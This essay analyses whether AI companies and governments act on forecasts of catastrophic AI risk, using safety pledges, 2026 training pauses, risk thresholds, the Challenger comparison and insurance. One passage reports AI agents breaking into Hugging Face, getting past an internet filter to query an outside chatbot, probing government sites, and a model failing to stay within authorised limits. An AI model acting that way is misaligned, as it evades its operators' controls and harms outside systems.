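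Executives who keep building may well believe their own warnings, because their incentives favor building either way. At the earlier value of $10 million per life, an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk costs each American $10,000 and the whole country $3.4 trillion. An engineer with $10 million in shares therefore gains far more than the risk costs him, even if he fully believes the warning. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If developing its systems added 0.1 points to everyone's risk, the harm to Americans alone would be more than twice that valuation.

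### Which pauses cost something

A company gives up little by making a safety promise until the promise stops it from doing something profitable. Anthropic had pledged to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

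One argument for the new policy is that if a company stops for six months while level with its rivals, they may move ahead, and the world gets the same systems from less careful people. Another is that a promise the company would break under pressure gives the public false comfort. But the leading companies are often close together, so Anthropic may rarely have the significant lead that the new pledge requires, and Anthropic itself judges whether it does. The new pledge also doesn't apply in a close race, when the old one would have been most useful.

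From July onwards, events tested the companies' conduct.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI pauses training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and holds back its largest planned training run until 28 August | Weeks of progress |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Some research time |
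| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace and commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators; Altman promises to match this | Little, unless the evaluators can delay a launch |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Progress, for as long as the pause lasts |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales, and time in which rivals can catch up |

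The most expensive actions all came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's August pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the Press Trust of India, the September pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to agents that had probed American government sites over the summer. GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. A model like that could lead to lawsuits and lost customers, so a company that thought extinction impossible might have shelved it too.

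A company would give much better evidence that it believes the forecast if it stopped while its systems were passing their tests and selling well. None of these pauses happened under those conditions. On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk, and two days later it began rolling the model out with the most dangerous capabilities restricted. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei asks in the essay for the whole industry and eventually the world to coordinate, so the launch didn't contradict it, but the launch shows how little one company gives up by asking. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed, and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety.

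OpenAI's call on 9 September for mandatory national regulation falls somewhere in between. Making the call cost nothing, but a strict law would cost the company a good deal, and would stop rivals from gaining an advantage when OpenAI holds back. Lobbying records will be better evidence than the announcement, since companies can praise regulation in general while opposing each bill.

### The risks that regulators tolerate

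Governments already decide how much danger an industry may impose on people. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is normally intolerable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until any further cut would cost grossly more than it is worth.

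| Forecast, spread evenly | One person's yearly risk of death | Multiple of the public limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of extinction within ten years | About 1 in 95 | 105 |
| 5% by 2058, if it means extinction | About 1 in 625 | 16 |
| Forecasting panel, slow progress: 0.08% by 2030 that over a tenth of people die | Between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Yann LeCun's ceiling of 0.01%, if it covers ten years | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |

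Even at LeCun's upper bound, the risk is ten times the level the HSE treats as broadly acceptable. A factory owner whose plant posed that much risk would have to show what she had done to reduce it.

The comparison is inexact because the HSE's limits apply to a single workplace, while the forecasts cover the combined risk from every AI developer in the world. Even so, dividing the first row among six companies leaves each one at more than 17 times the limit. AI might also prevent deaths by speeding up medicine, and regulators weigh benefits. The biggest difference is that engineers can estimate the risk from a chemical plant from the failure rates of its valves and pumps, whereas Geoffrey Hinton calls his 10% a gut feeling. But regulators would not let a plant open if its operator's only risk estimate were a gut feeling of 10%.

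### The low bar, and Challenger

The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) in response to commentators who dismissed the danger from AI as unlikely. He argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Someone warning of a disaster therefore doesn't have to show that it will probably happen.

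Price draws a comparison with the Challenger disaster. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching because they feared that rubber seals would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. They couldn't prove the seals would fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

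The engineers needed only a modest probability of disaster to justify a delay, because NASA would have lost little by waiting for a warmer day. Delaying AI by several years would sacrifice far more, in medical advances and perhaps in military advantage. Challenger's engineers also had evidence from worn seals on earlier flights. Price's low bar is therefore a strong reason to investigate the danger and take precautions that sacrifice little, but it doesn't show how much a country should give up for more demanding ones. That depends on calculations like Jones's estimate of collective spending.

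The American government's response in September 2026 demanded little. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord could still produce the evidence a later law would need if the auditors publish what they find. If they report only to the companies that pay them, it will mostly serve as something those companies can cite against proposed laws.

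### Why institutions behave differently from people

No single person in a government is in charge of the whole risk. One department is responsible for growth, another for weapons and a third for safety, while foreign governments control some of the laboratories. Each can truthfully say that it couldn't prevent a catastrophe alone and leave the decision to the others, but the woman with the pension has to make her decision herself.

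Short terms of office give politicians less reason to act on such a risk. If the risk is 10% over ten years, a president who serves for four has about a 4% chance of facing the catastrophe. Restricting AI would immediately reduce jobs, growth and her political donations. If the restrictions prevented a catastrophe, her opponents could say it would never have happened anyway.

Many official procedures also need a measured frequency before they can start. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, said in a speech that economists' tools suit small changes and risks that can be priced, and that economists are less comfortable with enormous events whose probabilities are themselves uncertain (Australian Treasury, May 2026). A cost-benefit analysis has a line for road deaths because there are records of them. An official who enters a 5% chance of losing control of AI has to defend that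 number, but she can leave the line blank, which in effect enters zero, without having to explain why.

To make money, insurers need to measure how often losses happen, and they need those losses not to happen all at once. An insurer can pay for 1,000 burnt houses because it also collects premiums on 999,000 that didn't burn. If thousands of businesses run the same AI model, one fault could produce thousands of claims in a week. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Other insurers sell cover for narrower failures. Armilla, a Canadian company backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, offers policies for losses caused by a chatbot that performs worse than promised.

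Nobody can usefully insure against extinction, since no one would be left to pay or collect. Insurance could still affect the risk indirectly if the law made AI companies carry large policies against smaller disasters, because insurers would then have a reason to inspect the companies and charge careless ones more. The United States has required something similar of nuclear power stations since 1957, but it also capped what their owners could owe, because private insurers would not cover the worst accident. A cap set too low would leave AI companies with little reason to prevent the worst disasters.

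The most important difference is that governments can change the probability, as spending on safety can. A government that ignores a 5% risk may leave everyone facing a higher risk than necessary.

### Waiting for evidence

Governments have defensible reasons to wait before regulating AI. Early rules may target the wrong systems, protect the largest companies from competition, and be hard to repeal. Acting on every forecast of catastrophe since 1932 would have wasted a great deal of money. If better evidence is coming soon, it may be better to wait for it.

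Suppose, to use invented figures, that a safety law would cost 100 and that there is a 20% chance the danger is real. If it is, passing the law now would prevent 1,000 of harm. Acting now is worth:

0.2 × 1,000 − 100 = 100

If the government waits two years and the truth becomes clear, it pays for the law only if the law is needed. Waiting is then worth 0.2 × (L − 100), where L is the harm the law can still prevent. This equals the value of acting now when L is 600, so waiting is better if the later law would still prevent more than 60% of the harm.

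This depends on a clear warning. If a real danger would become clear within two years only half the time, and the government acts only if it does, waiting is worth 0.1 × (L − 100). That is at most 90, even if the later law works perfectly, which is less than the value of acting now. Waiting is an especially bad choice for extreme dangers, because the catastrophe itself may be the first unmistakable evidence.

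A government can prepare before it decides by drafting the law, hiring inspectors and securing access to the laboratories, so that it loses little time if the warning comes. Suppose the warning is certain to come and acting now is worth 100. If a late, unprepared law would prevent only 500 of the harm, waiting is worth 80, and the government should act now. If preparation raises the 500 to 900, waiting is worth 160, so preparing and then waiting is better than acting now as long as the preparation costs less than 60.
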